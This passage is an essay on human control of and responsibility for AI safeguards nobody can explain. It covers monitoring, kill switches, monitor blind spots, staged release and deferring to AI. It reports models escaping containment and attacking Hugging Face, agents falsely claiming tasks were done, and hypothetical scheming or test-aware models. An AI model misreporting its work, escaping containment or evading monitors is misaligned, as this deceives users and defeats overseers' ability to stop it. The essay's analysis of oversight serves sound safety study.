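Noticing failures mainly serves the tracing condition, because it keeps somebody's understanding of the safeguard's effects up to date. Confinement serves the tracking condition, since a safeguard only has to respond properly to the situations it can meet. Withdrawal serves tracking too, because it lets people's reasons change what the system does. It also lets the person who meets the tracing condition act on what she knows, since a company that notices failures but cannot withdraw the recipe cannot stop the harm.

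Developers who check a random sample of conversations will find common failures but miss most rare ones. Suppose people have ten million conversations with the model each day, and the developers compare its claims with its logs in a random 10,000 of them. If one conversation in a thousand contains a false report, they will find about ten a day. If there is only one false report a day in total, they will find one roughly every 1,000 days. To catch rare failures, they have to rely on complaints or on a monitor that reads every conversation.

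### Separate lanes

Designers can also gain control over a machine by changing its surroundings. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a self-driving car that cannot deal safely with pedestrians and cyclists. It may still be under meaningful human control if it drives in separate lanes where it never meets them, even though the car itself is unchanged.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a similar argument about weapons by a scholar named Roorda. He thinks an autonomous weapon can stay under control with no operator involved in the attack, provided commanders follow a proper targeting procedure, such as NATO's. He argues that they will then use the weapon only where it can do what they intend, and that they are clearly responsible if they use it anywhere else. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that a person can control something from a distance, but they doubt that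 existing procedures are enough, because commanders may not understand the weapon well enough to know where it will work.

The company could restrict the model's use, much as lanes restrict where the car drives, by selling it only for office work in English, limiting the length of conversations and refusing to connect it to a telephone line. Road engineers know to keep cyclists out because cyclists are the car's weakness, but the developers don't know their recipe's weakness, so they would have to permit only the conditions they have tested.

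Restricting the recipe to a list of permitted conditions can prevent a failure that nobody understands, such as one that deleting old log entries might cause. If the list includes a complete log, the product team has to run new tests before it deletes anything. But somebody has to think of including the log. The tests had countless other features in common, and listing them all would rule out almost any use. Some idea of what the recipe's success depends on therefore helps developers decide which conditions to list.

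The company also has to be able to enforce its limits on use. It can refuse a telephone connection, but it cannot easily stop an office worker from asking the model about a rash.

### What a system can do and what it ought to do

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues propose four properties that engineers can build into a system to bring it closer to meaningful human control. One is a limit on where it operates. Car makers already define an "operational design domain", the roads, weather and traffic for which they designed an automated driving system. Outside that domain, the human driver is responsible. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add moral boundaries to these technical ones, as with a hammer, which can injure people but ought to be used on nails.

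Suppose a hospital pharmacy wants the company's model to confirm that it has checked medicine doses. The calculations resemble those in the tests, so the model can probably report on them honestly. But a false report could kill a patient, and the developers may decide their evidence is too weak for this use. Because people disagree about values and cannot easily measure them, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues expect such moral boundaries to remain blurred. They therefore want humans, not AI systems, to decide when a system may cross one.

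Another property is that people and AI systems should have compatible representations of the task and of each other's limits. If a driver believes the car is in control while its software leaves control to her, nobody is driving. In the company's case, an accountant may think "checked" means the model went through every figure, when it only recalculated the totals. The log would record a check, so comparing the report with the log would not reveal the misunderstanding.

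The four properties also include the rule that people's responsibility should match their ability and authority. More exactly, a person's ability to control a system should be at least as great as her authority over it, and her authority at least as great as her responsibility:

ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility.

A driver may be allowed to override an automated car but be unable to do so if the car warns her at the last second, or if her skills have faded from lack of practice. An engineer on the company's night shift would be in the same position if he were allowed to withdraw the model but had never seen its test results. The reviewer would have the opposite problem if people blamed her for failures but she could only write memos about them. The company could train the engineer and give the reviewer the power to stop the model.

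The remaining property is an explicit link between what the system does and what people decided. Anyone who makes a morally important decision should know at the time that she is responsible for it, and people should later be able to find the decisions that led to a particular outcome. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that this may be stricter than the original tracing condition. An investigator at the company could trace a false report about a tax return back to the choice of benchmark, the limits on use and the decision to release. She would know whom to ask about it, but she could not say which step of the recipe let the report through, so she would not know what to repair.

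Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues consider all four properties necessary but not sufficient for meaningful human control. Each comes in degrees, but a system that completely lacks one is not under such control. None of the properties requires a full explanation of how a system works, although the researchers write that explaining its actions can be essential for making people aware of their responsibility.

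### An agenda set in advance

Baum and colleagues doubt that watching an AI agent is enough to control it. A person who has to approve each of the dozens of messages the agent handles every hour might as well write them herself, but if she looks only at overall results, she may discover a harmful pattern too late.

Baum and colleagues draw on Sheridan's research on supervising automated machinery. In his account, a supervisor plans the task, teaches it to the machine, monitors the work, intervenes when necessary and learns from the result. Monitoring is the hardest part to do well for long, because attention drifts and people get used to anomalies. Baum and colleagues therefore move much of the human's work to before and after the agent acts.

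Before the agent starts work, the person in charge sets out a "normative agenda". It states what the agent is for, what it may and may not do, which values and commitments it should weigh when the rules don't settle a case, and when it must hand a decision back to a human. After the agent has worked within this agenda, she inspects what it did, looks for patterns across many actions, and revises the agenda before the next round.

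The cycle of specifying, operating and inspecting is useful because people often discover what they want only when they see something they dislike. For example, the company's developers might see a warning on every answer in a week of conversations, and only then realise that they want the model's warnings to be informative.

An agenda needs a mechanism that makes the agent follow it, and an unexplained recipe is a poor one. Baum and colleagues require the mechanism to preserve the structure of reasons, including their exceptions. A mechanism that hides the reasons behind "an opaque optimisation target" fails this requirement even if it behaves correctly in every case. Baum and colleagues also want revisions to take effect quickly, without full retraining each time. Nobody can read the developers' reasons in the company's recipe, and every revision requires a new search and new tests.

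Besides training, Baum and colleagues include limits built into the agent, such as restrictions on the tools it can use, and limits outside it, such as restricted networks and monitors that call in a human. The small program that consults the log before it lets the model say it has checked something would be one such limit. People can read its rule, and a programmer can add an exception in an afternoon. The training recipe would make the model more likely to be honest, and the program would enforce the most important rule.

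This would probably not satisfy Baum and colleagues, who apply their requirements to all these mechanisms, including training. If developers cannot meet the requirements that effective oversight of a high-risk agent depends on, Baum and colleagues want them to postpone its use. They think current agents generally fall short, and cite a study of agents in live use that listed eleven kinds of failure. In one, agents reported completing a task when they had not, which is the behaviour the company is trying to prevent.

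### Four kinds of failure

Baum and colleagues distinguish four kinds of failure and use them to determine who must answer for the harm. They discuss one person supervising an agent and leave aside cases where an institution is in charge, so applying their account to a company extends it beyond the cases they consider.

A specification failure is a gap or mistake in the agenda. The developers might forbid the model to claim checks it has not made, but forget about calculations it passes to another program. The model could then report a calculation as "checked" without breaking any rule, because the other program returned an answer. The person who set the agenda is accountable for this kind of failure.

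In a translation failure, the agenda is adequate but never reaches the agent in a usable form. For example, the developers may want honesty in long, messy conversations with accountants, while the benchmark that guided the search contains only short exam questions. A compliance failure happens later, when the agent is in use and does not keep to the agenda. For example, a model may have done well on a benchmark that included long conversations, but still invent checks for a customer three months after release. Baum and colleagues hold the system's provider answerable for both kinds of failure, because both come from the system's design.

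In an inspection failure, nobody compares what the agent did with the agenda. The company's logs might show the false reports, but the employee who should read them has moved on to the next release. She is responsible if she could have read the logs and did not, while the provider is responsible if the system produces records that no human can use.

The company sets the agenda and provides the system, so it has to answer for every failure, although different employees may be at fault. Without an explanation of the recipe, the company's developers will find it hard to tell translation failures from compliance failures. If the model gives a false report in a long conversation, training may never have made it honest in such conversations (a translation failure), or something in this conversation may have overridden the training (a compliance failure). Adding longer conversations to the benchmark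 would help with the first problem, and a limit outside the model might be better for the second. Developers who cannot tell which problem they have may need to try both remedies.

### Review and halting at OpenAI

OpenAI combines limits, monitoring and the power to stop a model. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes four kinds of protection: training models to behave as intended, running them in closed-off computing environments (sandboxing), using safeguards that block dangerous activity, and monitoring.

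A Japanese news report on the document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), explains how the emphasis changes across three stages of a model's life. During research, the model stays in a closed environment. Employees then use it in their work, where it may have access to the internet and the company's source code. Finally, OpenAI releases it to the public. A safety review assesses both the model and its safeguards before each move to wider use.

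OpenAI does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm during research, so it relies mainly on containment and monitoring. This is why there are separate lanes. Containment is less effective after release, and OpenAI then relies more on alignment, automatic filters and later investigation. A company that followed the same plan with an unexplained training method would depend most on that method after release, when the model had the most users.

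OpenAI has also built a central system for stopping research jobs. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system tracks the jobs that run models and halts their output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, describes the steps. The monitoring system sends Control Room the identity of the job to be stopped. When that job next asks a model for output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses if it does not. The delay occurs because the software stores permissions for a short time. If Control Room breaks down or somebody tampers with it, the software refuses all requests from the jobs it covers. OpenAI has separate arrangements for taking models that serve the public offline.

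An incident on 20 September 2026 shows that detecting a problem does not guarantee the ability to stop it. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that a research model got out of its restricted training environment. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a human acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It also decided to start a new training run rather than resume training the model involved.

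If the hypothetical company's model made 10,000 false reports a day, it would make about 1,040 more during a delay of two and a half hours, but only about four during a delay of 35 seconds.

A review before wider use is limited by the quality of the safety argument it examines. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. But it describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and says they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

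### Harm that nobody can undo

Monitoring and withdrawal help only after something has started to go wrong. If a filter lets through usable instructions for a chemical weapon to one person, switching it off a minute later will not retrieve them. Other harms are reversible at first but come to light too late. A bookkeeper who relied on a false report might learn of the error only when the tax office audits her client the following year.

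A company can reduce such harm by releasing its model in stages. If one per cent of users get the model first, a failure rate of one in a thousand causes 100 false reports a day instead of 10,000. If a program compared every claimed check with the log, the developers would probably discover the problem on the first day.

This works for failures that appear early and do limited damage each time, but not for a model that behaves well until the stakes are high, since a small release might never trigger the bad behavior. For such a model, the limits have to be in place before the first serious opportunity for harm. If the developers cannot make those limits reliable, they should not release it.

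### People who stop looking

People tend to trust automated systems too much, especially after a long period without trouble, so the employee who watches the company's monitor may be least attentive when the first serious failure occurs.

Written procedures can hide this. Baum and colleagues warn of an "illusion of control", in which agendas and inspection records satisfy a regulator without changing what the system does. They claim that their account makes the illusion easier to recognise, but not that it prevents it. An outsider can ask, for example, whether the agenda contains real reasons and whether anybody has looked for patterns in the records.

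Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat people's attention as part of the design, along with the machine and its surroundings. For cars with assisted cruise control, they recommend studying when drivers are actually able and motivated to do their part, and using training and licensing to close any gaps. The company could run a similar study by mixing 20 known false reports into the records its employees review. If the employees find only six, the company knows that its human review misses most such failures in practice.

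### Monitors that nobody can explain

No team can read ten million conversations a day, so the company needs an AI monitor. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI uses monitoring models to examine the reasoning and actions of models in training, and that these monitors can raise an alert or pause a job directly. If nobody can explain how the monitor works either, the developers need good reason to believe it would detect a failure. They could add a second monitor to check the first, but then they would need good reason to trust the second. In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

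The regress can stop if at least one check does not depend on another unexplained model. As with AI review of research, people can confirm what the monitor flags and plant failures to measure how much it misses. An ordinary program can use the log to verify a claim that a check was done. OpenAI's switch also includes a step that does not depend on such a model, because refusing a job that lacks permission requires no judgment about what the model is doing. However, the decision to stop the job may still come from a monitoring model.

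An imperfect monitor can still help a great deal if its mistakes are unrelated to the safeguard's. Suppose the recipe lets through a false report in one conversation in 1,000, and the monitor misses one in ten of those. Then only one conversation in 10,000 contains an uncaught false report. But if the monitor shares the model's blind spots, it may miss nearly all of them, and the rate stays close to one in 1,000. Tests with planted failures will not reveal this overlap if the planted cases are unlike the ones both systems miss.

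The chain of monitors for false reports about calculations can end with a program that people understand, but no comparable log exists for a model's hidden goals. A monitor for scheming would face the same obstacles as tests for scheming, and adding more monitors would not remove them.

### Nothing to go back to

Switching off a weapon stops its attacks, but removing a safeguard leaves a model less protected, so the company has to find a replacement or withdraw the model as well. Filters are fairly easy to replace because they run alongside the model. A training recipe has already changed the model's weights, so the company would have to restore an earlier version.

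The executive may have no good way to use the authority to withdraw the recipe, because the earlier version of the model may be worse. Suppose the earlier version made false reports in 1 per cent of conversations, and the recipe reduced this to 0.1 per cent in tests. After release, the developers discover that the real rate is 0.5 per cent. The recipe has achieved less than they promised, but going back would double the number of false reports. Taking the model offline would prevent them all, but by then thousands of firms may depend on it for their accounts.

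Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system can bring it to a halt "in a safe state". Removing a safeguard does not leave a model in a safe state, so developers have to prepare one before release. The company could keep an older model with safeguards it understands better, or a reduced service in which the model does calculations but cannot tell users that it has checked them. It would have to test this fallback, practise switching to it, and pay every month to keep it working as customers' software changes, even if it never uses it. If it stops paying, it will gradually lose the ability to withdraw the recipe, although the executive will still have the formal authority to do so.

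## Taking responsibility for a safeguard one does not understand

Suppose the company's executive knows how hard it will be to withdraw the recipe and releases the model anyway. She tells the board that nobody can explain the recipe, that she has studied the test results, and that she takes full responsibility for what the model does. Her announcement meets part (b) of the tracing condition, because she clearly expects people to hold her to account. It doesn't help meet part (a), because she knows no more about the recipe than before. Whether the announcement can still make up for some of her ignorance depends on what people need from the person responsible.

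### Four responsibility gaps

Matthias's responsibility gap concerns blame, but people want a responsible person to do more than take the blame. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) distinguishes four forms of responsibility and argues that AI can create a gap in each.

Culpability means deserving blame for a wrong because of what one intended, knew or controlled. A culpability gap arises when everyone involved has a good excuse. After an avoidable crash, an automated car's driver, its manufacturer, the software suppliers and the traffic regulator may all truthfully say that they could not have predicted it. Large bureaucracies produced such gaps long before machines could learn. The company's developers might be excused for a harm that nobody had reason to consider, but not for false reports, which they could foresee.

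Moral accountability is the duty to explain one's reasons and actions to other people, who may ask simply because they want to understand. A doctor who relies on an opaque diagnostic program may be unable to tell her patient the reasons for a diagnosis. Similarly, if a bookkeeper asks why the model's output falsely stated that it had checked a tax return, the company cannot tell her, because nobody knows. The executive can still explain why she released a model that sometimes does this, so only the model's behaviour is left unexplained.

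Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also worry about what engineers can explain to each other. If a new developer asks why the recipe includes a certain step, her colleagues may only be able to say that the best-scoring version had it. That leaves them little to discuss, and they may never notice that they disagree about what the recipe is for.

Public accountability is officials' duty to justify their conduct to a forum that can question them, judge them and impose consequences. Officials who met citizens in person used to have considerable discretion. Digital systems have moved much of it to programmers and data analysts, often in private firms, whose work the public rarely sees. In the United States, some contractors could not or would not explain why their software had misallocated welfare benefits. If a benefits office used the company's model to tell claimants that it had checked their income,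 even a contractor willing to disclose everything could not fully explain why the model had produced a false report.

Active responsibility is the forward-looking duty to prevent harm and promote goals that society shares. Some people do not see that they have this duty, such as a manager who sincerely believes that her product's effects on privacy are not her concern. Others see it but lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it. For example, soldiers may know they must use a new weapon lawfully but still break the law because they have had too little training or cannot resist pressure from their superiors.

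The executive's announcement shows that she sees her duty, which has some value in a company where everyone could assume that safety is somebody else's job. But she still cannot say where the recipe will fail, and making the announcement does not help her find out. She lacks knowledge she needs, as the undertrained soldiers do.

### Owing an answer without being at fault

The philosopher Maximilian Kiener thinks that AI creates too much responsibility, not too little. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, understands responsibility as answerability, which means that others can reasonably ask a person to give her reasons for what she did. He proposes that a person is answerable for a harm if two things are true:

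- she caused the harm
- she already had a duty to guard against harm of that kind.

He calls this strict moral answerability, because it applies even if she did nothing wrong. His main example comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A lorry driver runs over a child, although he was driving carefully and could not have foreseen the accident. He caused the death, and everyone who drives has a duty to guard against collisions. The child's parents may therefore demand an answer from him, and he owes them one.

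The driver might answer simply that he did his best and failed, and that the failure was beyond his control. He does not have to explain the causes in detail. An eyewitness could do that without being answerable for anything. This makes the idea useful for a safeguard that nobody can explain. Without knowing why the recipe works, the executive could still tell the bookkeeper what the company knew about false reports, how it tested for them, why it thought the new model was better than the old one, and what it will do now.

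Kiener bases his argument on the legal philosopher John Gardner's idea that a reason does not disappear when someone fails to act on it, but becomes a reason to do the next best thing. A parent who could not take her children to the beach today should take them tomorrow, or at least apologise. The driver can no longer avoid hitting the child, so the next best thing is to acknowledge his part and assure the parents that he took care. If he dismissed the death as bad luck that had nothing to do with him, he would disrespect them. Kiener presents this as the best explanation of such cases, not as a proof.

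The philosopher David Shoemaker denies that the driver is answerable. On his view, people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement, and a careful driver has no judgement to reconsider. He also argues that to be answerable, a person must have had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against what she did. Baum and colleagues adopt Kiener's reply that such opportunities can come before an accident as well as during it. The driver could not avoid the child, but he could check his brakes beforehand, and checking them was a response to the reasons against hitting people.

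This dispute matters less for the developers than for the driver. The developers decided to rely on a recipe that none of them could explain. If it fails, they have that judgement to reconsider, so they may be answerable even by Shoemaker's standard.

Someone who owes an answer may not deserve blame. She can justify her decision, admit that it was wrong but offer an excuse, or argue that the harm lay outside her role or that her system did not cause it. If none of these applies, she can apologise. Baum and colleagues add that the injured person keeps the right to an answer even if nobody can reconstruct what the AI system did. Strict answerability can therefore close the part of the accountability gap that concerns the decision to release, though the bookkeeper will still not learn why the model misled her.

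The executive's announcement may itself matter. In a later book, Kiener (2025) treats taking responsibility as a normative power, an ability to change what one owes to others by an act such as a promise. If he is right, an executive who had no part in choosing the recipe could still owe its users an answer after taking responsibility for it. *Responsibility Before Freedom* gives such acts an even larger role. It argues that nobody should be free to act unless others can blame or punish them for violating people's rights. Machines do not meet this condition, but a machine can act as a user's representative, under the user's own right to act, if she lets it.

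Neither kind of commitment allows the company to release whatever it likes. Baum and colleagues regard the decision to use a system as part of the duty to guard against harm, so the company must still postpone using a system that nobody can oversee properly, even if it promises to answer for the results.

### The person who absorbs the blame

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the phrase "moral crumple zone" for a person who protects an automated system and its makers by absorbing the blame when it fails, as the front of a car protects the people inside by crumpling in a crash. TU Delft's *Ensuring that humans don’t become a machine's moral crumple zone* describes the risk in driver-assisted cars. Manufacturers such as Tesla say the driver is responsible at all times, but in many accidents the driver had no realistic chance to intervene in time.

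Strict answerability could make this worse. Suppose the company names its reviewer the "owner" of the recipe, gives her three days to study it and ignores her objections. After a scandal, it sends her to explain the failure to journalists. Because answerability does not require fault, she remains answerable even if she shows that she did her job well.

Defenders of strict answerability can point out that many people may be answerable for the same harm. When an automated vehicle kills someone, engineers, testers, compliance officers, interface designers and users may all have contributed. Baum and colleagues reject the idea that more responsibility for one person leaves less for the others. The executive therefore owes a full answer whatever the reviewer says. Baum and colleagues also distinguish answering from being blamed, but an angry public may not, and the person who answers publicly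 can lose her career before anyone has considered her excuses.

If a person is answerable for a safeguard because she had an opportunity to take precautions, then a reviewer whose company gave her no such opportunity has little to answer for, and the people who designed her job have a great deal to answer for. A company can check whether it is making her a scapegoat by asking whether it would have released the model even if she had said no. If so, it should not present her as the person responsible.

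### Answers that come too late

A more basic objection is that answering for a harm does not prevent it. If a filter lets through instructions for a chemical weapon, an executive's willingness to explain why she used the filter does little for the victims.

People who expect to answer for something tend to take more care. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci note that the prospect of having to explain oneself makes people more aware of how their actions affect others. An executive who imagines the bookkeeper's questions may ask for another month of tests, or for an experiment to find out which steps of the recipe matter. This works only if some precaution would reveal the problem. Where nobody knows how to test for a failure, as with scheming in highly capable models, a conscientious developer may be no better at preventing it than a careless one. She can still refuse to release the model, but then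 she is avoiding the risk rather than taking responsibility for it.

### Asking about risk instead of blame

In *The risks of autonomous machines*, Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) propose asking whether a machine is under enough control instead of who is to blame. They argue that responsibility gaps do not exist, because some harms are accidents for which nobody deserves blame, and the blame for others belongs indirectly to designers, manufacturers or regulators.

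Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, add that the very idea of a responsibility gap contradicts itself:

1. In a responsibility gap, blame is fitting but nobody can be to blame.
2. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone.
3. There can be a reason to do something only if it is possible to do it.
4. So if blame is fitting, someone can be to blame, which contradicts the first line.

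The argument depends on the third line, which a critic could deny, and it concerns only blame. Even if it succeeds, a doctor may still be unable to explain a patient's diagnosis. But it does show that a terrible outcome alone does not establish a gap in blame.

They think the real problem is a control gap, which a machine has if its actual control over what it does falls short of the moral control it should have or imitate. In practice, such a machine exposes people to an unacceptable risk. A drunk driver has a control gap even if he gets home without hitting anyone, while a sober driver who has an accident because the sun is in her eyes may not have one. The standard can be stricter for machines than for people, since we forgive some human weaknesses that machines need not have.

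People who design, build or regulate a machine have a duty to make sure it has no control gap. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks name four ways to do this: making the machine a moral agent, meaningful human control, safety engineering, and social control.

The developers can therefore ask about a control gap before anyone has suffered harm, without having to find a culprit. Meaningful human control also becomes one remedy among several. For example, the small program that checks the log might reduce the risk of false reports to an acceptable level even if nobody can explain the recipe. On this view, the company would have done its duty about those reports, even if the recipe alone failed Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions.

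Developers have to know how large the risk is. A filter against chemical weapons may have no control gap, but its developers may have no way to find out. Their duty is to make sure there is no gap, and a company that releases the filter in the hope that it works has not fulfilled that duty, even if the filter never fails.

They also have to decide which risks are acceptable. The philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller compare machines with bridges, which occasionally collapse without anyone being culpable. Society accepts this if the builders took all reasonable precautions. Simpson and Müller would allow a new technology if it reduces the total risk, minimises the risk to each person, and keeps failures as rare as is technically feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some culpability gaps are acceptable, but reply that this argument comes close to assuming what it should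 prove. Engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, but lawyers are still arguing about what it means for AI. Nobody has yet settled how many tests of an unexplained safeguard, or how much effort to explain it, would count as reasonable.

### California's case against OpenAI

Courts may have to rule on reasonable care before philosophers or engineers agree about it. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a July incident in which agents running on its experimental models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The intrusion involved about 700 agents and lasted roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

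In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta writes that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" but also that OpenAI knew its models "do not behave predictably", which seem to conflict. He reconciles the two claims on the grounds that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous, and did so in a flawed environment without proper oversight, so it could have foreseen some kind of attack without knowing which system the agents would choose or how they would get in. This is close to Fischer and Tognazzini's view that a person needs to foresee only the general kind of harm. On this argument, ignorance about the models does not excuse the company, because knowing that they were unpredictable gave it a reason to guard them better.

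The suit relies on a state law against unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices and on public nuisance rules, which protect rights a community shares. Bonta wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's conduct and make it surrender any profits from the alleged violations. Xinhua reports that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports a company spokesman's reply that the suit singles out OpenAI for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. He also said that OpenAI had published detailed reports on the incident and strengthened its safeguards.

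Bonta also seeks a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. If the court counted one violation by each defendant for each of 80 incidents, the total would be $400,000, a small sum for a large company. If it instead counted one for each of a million misled users, the total would be $5 billion. The incentive that liability creates therefore depends heavily on how the court counts violations.

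These are allegations, and they concern containment and monitoring, not a training method that nobody can explain. Even if California won, that would not establish that using such a method is unlawful. But California also alleges that OpenAI misled people about its safeguards, and the hypothetical company could face a similar charge if it advertised an "honest" model after testing only the model's reports about calculations.

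Other claims require even less knowledge from the company. In June 2026, Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over ChatGPT, claiming strict liability as well as negligence, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Under strict liability, unlike strict answerability, a defendant cannot escape by proving that she took care. Strict liability can secure compensation for a victim even when no human understands what caused the harm, so having to pay for a safeguard's failures is not evidence that a company controlled it.

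### Reliable safeguards that nobody controls

A safeguard can be reliable without being under control, and people can keep control of an arrangement that contains an unreliable part.

| | Reliable | Unreliable |
|---|---|---|
| **Under meaningful human control** | A program that lets the model report a check only if the log contains one. The developers understand the rule and can change it. | A list of banned words on a small forum. It misses many insults, but the moderators know this and read every message themselves. |
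| **Not under meaningful human control** | A recipe that would prevent deception in every situation, although nobody can show that it would. | A recipe that makes a model honest only when a question looks like a test, which its developers have not noticed. |

The word list would fail the tracking condition if it were used alone. It belongs in the top row because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply their conditions to people and machines together, and here the moderators catch what the list misses.

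The bottom row shows the company's difficulty. Both recipes might have the same scores and equally readable code, and neither might have an explanation. An outsider who knew everything would use the reliable one, but the developers do not know which one they have. Control is useful in practice largely because it lets people tell a reliable safeguard from one that has only looked reliable so far.

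A company may still sometimes use a safeguard it does not control. If the recipe is an extra layer, and other safeguards that people understand would catch its failures, it may do some good and little harm. The developers can then control the whole arrangement, as the forum's moderators do, without claiming to control the recipe.

### Relying on the judgement of AI systems

The developers might have better evidence about which recipe they have if they could trust the agents that made it. Suppose the agents judge a recipe's safety correctly 95 times out of 100, and the reviewer 80 times. If she has the last word and always follows her own opinion, the company will make 20 mistakes per 100 recipes instead of five, so insisting on human judgement would make its users less safe.

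In *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research considers a much more ambitious version of this idea, in which AI systems take over nearly all the work of making later systems safe, along with strategic decisions about risk. In 2025 the researcher Joshua Clymer called such a handover "passing the buck" to AI. Redwood expects that companies will find it increasingly uncompetitive to keep making decisions themselves as AI systems improve. It also expects that people will eventually be unable to control very capable systems, meaning to stay safe even if a system is working against them. If there is no time to do better, relying on systems that deserve trust may be the least bad option.

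It sets demanding conditions for this:

- The AI systems must not be scheming.
- They must do good work even on confusing, open-ended tasks whose results people cannot check.
- They should be only slightly more capable than the task requires, because it is harder to align more capable systems and they are more likely to scheme.
- They must stay corrigible, meaning that they continue to accept correction from a group of people or from an institution that people ultimately run.

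The hope is that systems that are good enough at the start will make their successors better still. Redwood Research calls this the "basin of good deference" and admits that it may not exist or may be very hard to reach. If the start is good, Redwood estimates that the systems have a better than 90 per cent chance of managing the risks with a lead of perhaps a month over rivals. It warns that deferring in a hurry would be extremely risky and that more time would be far better.

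A company might defer to agents only in part, letting them judge which recipes are promising while people make the release decisions. This resembles ordinary reliance on experts, and it is reasonable for tasks where the agents have a good record and somebody can verify a sample of their answers.

The case is weakest for safeguards against scheming, where the company most needs help. Redwood's discussion mostly assumes that developers have dealt with scheming separately and that the systems do not behave differently when they are being tested. A company that wants to know whether its safeguard prevents scheming cannot start from those assumptions, because they include much of what it is trying to find out. The figure of 95 out of 100 has the same weakness, because the developers could measure it only on recipes whose safety they could establish some other way.

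### What control adds to reliability

Suppose the developers somehow knew that an uncontrolled recipe was highly reliable. People could still have reasons to want control over it.

One reason is fairness. Imagine that false reports fall from 1 per cent of conversations to 0.1 per cent, but that all the remaining ones occur among the 2 per cent of conversations that are in Welsh. Welsh speakers would receive a false report in 5 per cent of those conversations, five times as often as before, which the average would not show. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci similarly object to the view that fewer accidents overall are enough to justify a technology, because it neglects individual rights and the distribution of risk. Developers could measure reliability for each group, as a defender of reliability might suggest, but somebody would still have to decide which groups to compare and how much extra risk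 any of them should bear, and those are decisions about what the safeguard is for.

Another is that people change their minds, and a recipe may go on reliably doing what its developers no longer want.

Another reason concerns how people treat each other. Kiener argues that someone who answers to the people she has harmed respects them as people with claims of their own. A perfectly reliable system would rarely harm anyone, but it would still affect people who could ask why it treats them as it does. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also value accountability for more than its results, because explaining our actions to one another is part of living as reflective people. Veluwenkamp argues that meaningful human control would matter even if there were no responsibility gaps, because it should place control with the right person.

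Control still has to be weighed against other concerns. Most patients would take a life-saving medicine that nobody could explain, and most parents would want a filter that reliably kept nerve gas recipes from terrorists, whoever or whatever designed it. Control matters more when a system settles questions on which people reasonably disagree. Even Redwood Research wants humans to keep control of long-term decisions about values, such as how to govern the Earth, after they have handed over the technical work.

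### Four options for the developers

A company with a promising recipe it cannot explain can demand an explanation before adopting it, use a weaker method it understands, restrict the model's use, or wait.

Demanding an explanation makes most sense when a modest one would be enough. For example, a few weeks of experiments may be enough for developers to learn which features of a conversation the model's honesty depends on, and what they learn may help with the next recipe too. They should set a deadline and decide beforehand what would count as an answer. Otherwise they may accept the first plausible explanation when the release date approaches.

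The choice between the recipe and a weaker method depends on how bad a hidden failure would be. Say the old model makes false reports in 1 per cent of conversations. A method that the developers understand reduces this to 0.4 per cent, and they are confident in that figure. The unexplained recipe achieves 0.1 per cent in tests, but there is a chance q that it will do badly in real use and produce false reports in 2 per cent of conversations. Its expected rate, in per cent, is

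0.1 × (1 − q) + 2 × q.

This is below 0.4 as long as q is less than about 16 per cent, so the recipe could be the better choice even if the developers seriously doubt it. If a hidden failure affected 30 per cent of conversations instead, q would have to be below about 1 per cent. The calculation treats all false reports as equally bad. An average is a poor guide when a failure could kill thousands of people, and in that case the understood method is preferable unless it is too weak to be safe.

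A company can also use both the recipe and the method it understands. The understood method then limits the damage that the recipe's failures can do, unless the recipe weakens it, for example by training the model to phrase its claims in ways that the log-checking program does not recognise. The developers would therefore have to test the two together.

Restricting use makes sense when there is good evidence that a recipe works, but only for a narrow range of tasks, such as office calculations. The company loses some customers, but it can widen the range as it learns more. Restrictions offer little protection if the model might deliberately get around them, or if the dangerous cases look just like the permitted ones.

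Waiting also has drawbacks. Users keep a model that, judging by the recipe's tests, makes ten times as many false reports as one made with the recipe would. A rival may also take the market with something worse, but every company can make that argument, and if all of them accept it, nobody waits. A delay is useful only if something changes in the meantime. The developers might use it to run experiments, build a fallback or develop a test for a failure they cannot yet detect, and they should say in advance which result would allow them to go ahead.

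If the risk is false reports about calculations, the company has no strong reason to wait. It could release the model for office work with the log-checking program in place, tell customers what it has and has not tested, and keep investigating the recipe. For a highly capable model that might be scheming, a weaker method would not be enough, restrictions might not hold, and an explanation may be years away. If the developers have no other evidence that the model is safe, they should wait, even if the executive is willing to take full responsibility for releasing it.
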